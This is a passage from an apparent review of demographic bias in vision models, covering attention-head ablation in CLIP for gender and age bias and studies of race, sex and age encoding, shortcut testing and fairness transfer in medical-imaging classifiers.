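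This left four heads in the last three layers. Replacing their direct contributions with averages lowered the overall V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%, which is about 107 more photographs classified correctly. As a control, the researchers ablated four random heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times. The average V stayed at 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and accuracy averaged 64.16%.

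The selected heads clearly had an effect that random heads didn't. But the researchers searched for the thresholds on the same photographs they used to report the result, and they did no such search for the random heads. The search probably doesn't account for the whole drop in V, which is more than nine times the variation between random sets. A test on photographs not used in the search would show how much of the effect remains.

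One head in the final layer, L23H4, accounted for most of the effect. TextSpan had labelled it with phrases such as "A photo of a woman". The table shows how CLIP classified the doctors.

| | Men as doctors | Men as nurses | Women as doctors | Women as nurses | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CLIP | 37.2% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.2% | 0.399 |
| L23H4 ablated | 38.3% | 37.8% | 26.3% | 60.9% | 0.237 |
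| All four heads ablated | 38.3% | 36.7% | 29.6% | 55.3% | 0.212 |

Results improved greatly for women without getting worse for men. CLIP still called female doctors nurses much more often than male doctors, though the gap fell from 38.8 to 18.6 points. As with the location heads in Waterbirds, other heads or later layers may account for the remaining gap. The photographs of women and men may also differ in ways other than gender, since FACET shows different people in different places. If more of the women wear scrubs and more of the men wear white coats, part of the gap comes from clothing rather than from how CLIP treats gender.

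The results for craftspeople are less encouraging. CLIP mistook 38.6% of the women for sellers but only 14.2% of the men. After the ablation, its accuracy rose from 31.6% to 41.1% for women and fell from 41.5% to 38.6% for men, leaving it slightly higher for women. Because this class has nearly four times as many men as women, CLIP classified 15 more women correctly but about 17 fewer men.

Accuracy rose for 11 of the 19 occupations with a significant gender difference, fell for seven and stayed the same for one. It fell most for nurses, by 5.4 points. Yasser and colleagues explain that the heads had made the classifier more likely to label pictures "nurse", which helped when the person was one. They don't report whether the loss fell on male or female nurses, so it's unclear whether the gap between them narrowed. They conclude that ablation is useful for diagnosis but not as a remedy, because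 it can move a bias from one group to another without removing it.

### Age

Only seven of the 42 occupations showed a significant difference by age. The same search selected three heads for age, again including L23H4. Ablating them lowered the overall V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222, but lowered the V for gender by 0.015. CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones, and the ablation raised the V for guards from 0.238 to 0.247.

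Yasser and colleagues leave open whether CLIP spreads information about age over many heads or the search is bad at finding it. The phrases for the middle group included "adult" and "grown-up", which also fit most people in the other two groups. There is also little data for testing age. Only 29 of the guards are in the older group, so the 44.8% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

### Locate-Then-Correct on occupations

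Yeo and colleagues report that Locate-Then-Correct, which amplifies some heads as well as ablating others, has a much larger effect on gender bias. They tested it on GenderBias-VL, a set of computer-generated pictures of both men and women in each of 177 occupations. CLIP had to choose between the true occupation and one associated with the opposite gender, such as pilot and flight attendant. The researchers used 25 occupations to find the heads and the other 152 for testing.

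The measure is the absolute difference between CLIP's accuracy on men and on women, averaged over occupations. The table shows this average in percentage points for the ten most biased occupations, with the average over all occupations in brackets.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CLIP | 74.0 (16.3) | 54.7 (12.9) | 67.7 (15.2) |
| Ablation only | 43.9 (10.9) | 43.7 (10.7) | 59.5 (12.4) |
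| Amplification only | 18.2 (10.7) | 24.8 (10.3) | 30.3 (10.6) |
| Both, on random heads | 30.5 (12.2) | 35.3 (14.6) | 33.4 (15.0) |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 10.0 (9.4) | 18.0 (9.8) | 27.4 (10.1) |

In ViT-B, the gap fell from 74.0 to 10.0, but editing random heads also brought it down to 30.5. In ViT-H, editing random heads did almost as well as editing the chosen ones. The ten occupations had the largest gaps in the unaltered model, so almost any change to the model would be likely to shrink those gaps. The averages over all occupations are a better guide. On those averages, editing random heads clearly reduced the gap only in ViT-B, while the full method reduced it in all three models, by between a quarter and two fifths.

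The remaining gap may be partly due to chance. The test set has about 17 pictures per gender for each occupation. If CLIP's true accuracy were 90% for both men and women, and its errors were independent, its measured accuracy on the two samples would differ by about 8 points on average.

The headline figures can't show which study found the more important heads, because the studies differ in almost everything that affects the size of the result. FACET has photographs of real people and 42 possible answers, while GenderBias-VL has generated pictures and two possible answers. V counts all of CLIP's answers, whereas the accuracy gap counts only correct ones. The figure of 10.0 describes the worst ten occupations, and most of the improvement comes from amplification, which the FACET study didn't use. Ablation alone reduced the gap in those occupations by a fifth in ViT-L, while in FACET it reduced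 the accuracy gap between male and female doctors by nearly two thirds, from 23.8 points to 8.7.

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the heads they had found using occupations affect gender bias in other searches. They asked CLIP to find pictures of, for example, "a evil person" or "a criminal person" in FairFace, a collection of faces. They then measured how far the top 1,000 results departed from an equal split between men and women, which is a form of demographic parity. Ablating the heads roughly halved the measure in ViT-B, from 31.3 to 16.8, or from about 68% of one gender to 59%. In ViT-L it fell only from 30.1 to 26.2, and in ViT-H from 13.3 to 12.0. The training data is probably one source of the bias. Girrbach and colleagues found that men appear in it 57% more often than expected in pictures whose captions contain words about crime.

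### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they also worked on images from other hospitals. Radiologists had generally believed that they couldn't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and that race therefore played no part in reading one.

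The researchers tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the recorded diseases at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build 0.65. The networks still worked when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, or trained on images from a single scanner. In most cases a ninth of the image was enough. None of these tests revealed a particular feature that an engineer could erase.

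The finding doesn't hold equally for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of race were less accurate, didn't transfer well between institutions, and seemed to depend on other known differences between the patient groups. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), which covers 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 25 organs, reports an average AUC of 0.83 for predicting sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race.

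*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a finding by Glocker and colleagues that networks trained to detect a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday ImageNet photographs. Since ImageNet training does not reward learning about race, diagnostic training had added little, and any use of race as a cue was probably minor.

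### Testing whether a diagnosis depends on age or race

Researchers can't easily change a patient's age in an X-ray the way they can swap the background behind a bird. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, instead changed the network, adding a second output that predicts age from the same features it uses for the diagnosis. Training this output normally made the features encode age more strongly, while reversing the sign of its training signal made them encode age less. They varied the strength of the signal to produce 125 networks for each task, then tested whether the networks that encoded age more strongly were also less fair.

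They measured unfairness by how much the rate of positive answers changes with age, separately for ill and healthy patients, which corresponds to equalised odds. The first task was to detect effusion, fluid around the lungs. They also removed some training images to make age a stronger or weaker predictor of the disease.

| Training data for effusion | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
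|---|---|
| Original (ill patients about 3 years older) | 0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased (ill patients about 11 years older) | 0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | −0.12 (not significant) |

(The signs are reversed from the paper, which measures encoding by the error in predicting age.)

Among networks that encoded age equally well, with an average error of about nine years, those trained on the balanced data were almost perfectly fair, while in those trained on the biased data the odds of a positive answer changed by about 47% per decade of age. The amount of age information in a network therefore doesn't show whether its diagnosis depends on age.

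The same test suggested that a classifier for enlarged hearts used race as a cue. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. For acne, the researchers found unequal performance and strong encoding of age, but the two were not significantly correlated (0.18, p = 0.075), and they concluded that something else probably caused the inequality. The contrast with effusion is weak, because the correlation for effusion on the original data was statistically significant but only slightly higher, at 0.22.

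*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, 2025) studied the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, comparing networks trained on deliberately biased data with ordinary ones. The networks included a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer. The regions that mattered to its diagnosis overlapped with those that identify the patient's sex (correlations of 0.66 and 0.67), but much less with those that identify race (0.08). The overlap for sex is evidence that the transformer used sex as a cue, but not proof, because the same parts of the brain may differ with both sex and disease.

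### Fairness at another hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network that is fair where it was trained stays fair elsewhere. They trained 3,456 convolutional networks on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, using six training methods and several diagnoses, and tested them on images from five other collections. They focused on *underdiagnosis*, in which the network labels an ill patient healthy. Underdiagnosis rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups.

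In the five cases Yang and colleagues highlight, networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger gaps in error between groups, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82. These results seem to conflict with those of Brown and colleagues because the comparisons differ. Yang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same data for the same diagnosis, and Brown and colleagues sometimes found a link in such comparisons too. The link does not hold across networks trained on different data.

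On new images from Boston, group DRO and a method that penalises the network for encoding the attribute closed most of the gap between the oldest and youngest patients in diagnosing enlarged hearts, with little change in AUC. This fairness didn't reliably carry over to images from other collections. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be *less* fair on those collections. Overall accuracy transferred well in every combination, so a hospital that checks only accuracy wouldn't notice the loss of fairness.

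The gap between two groups changes when a network's performance falls more for one group than for the other. One network trained at Stanford underdiagnosed men and women at almost the same rate there. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about three points that nobody could have predicted from the Stanford results.

A developer who has no images from the new hospital can still choose between networks by measuring how much each one encodes about the attribute. On average over 42 tests, the network that encoded the least was fairer on data from other sites than the network with the smallest fairness gap on the developer's own data. The published p-values for this difference are extremely small, but they appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same 42 tests. If so, more resampling would shrink them further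 without adding any evidence. The advantage may be real, but it's much less certain than the p-values imply.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested the removal of demographic information from newer models that other researchers had pretrained on large image collections. They erased everything in the image vectors that a linear classifier could use to predict age, sex or race, and then trained new classifiers. Gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups shrank, which shows that the erased information had contributed to them. That information may have included real signs of disease that become more common with age.

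### Other causes of unequal errors

A performance gap between groups doesn't prove that the classifier uses a demographic cue. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a chest X-ray network encoded sex most strongly (AUC 0.93), then age (0.82) and race (0.77), but the performance gap was smallest for sex (1.6 points), larger for age (4.1) and largest for race (8.7). This suggests that stronger encoding doesn't lead to larger gaps, but the study measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises with the share of patients who have the disease. Groups with different disease rates would therefore have different scores even if the network detected the disease equally well in all of them.

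Brown and colleagues list several other causes. A disease may look different in different groups, as hair loss does in men and women, and the training set may contain too few examples of one form. Images of some patients may be of poorer quality. The labels may also be wrong more often for one group. If doctors tend to overlook a disease in some patients, they record those patients as healthy, and a correct detection then counts as an error in the evaluation.

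*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that the underdiagnosis of Black patients tends to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases. This weakens the case that race is the cue, but these patients are still underdiagnosed, and the developer still has to find out why. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a model with board-certified radiologists and finds that the model has larger gaps between demographic groups. Difficult images alone can't easily explain this, since they should affect the radiologists too.

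### The cost of equal error rates

Equalised odds and calibration generally can't both hold when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another are ill, and a classifier detects 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in both. The classifier satisfies equalised odds, but 77% of the patients it flags in the first group are ill, compared with only 47% in the second, so a doctor who treats all flagged patients alike will overtreat the second group.

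Yang and colleagues found this conflict in networks that classify X-rays as free of disease or not. The networks with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis between groups had larger gaps in calibration, and they scored worse on two measures of overall performance. The researchers warn that enforcing equal error rates often lowers performance for everyone.

Some attributes, such as sex, are also legitimate evidence. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so a classifier that ignored sex would lose useful information. One that uses sex correctly will be more accurate on average, but it will also need stronger signs of disease to detect breast cancer in a man.
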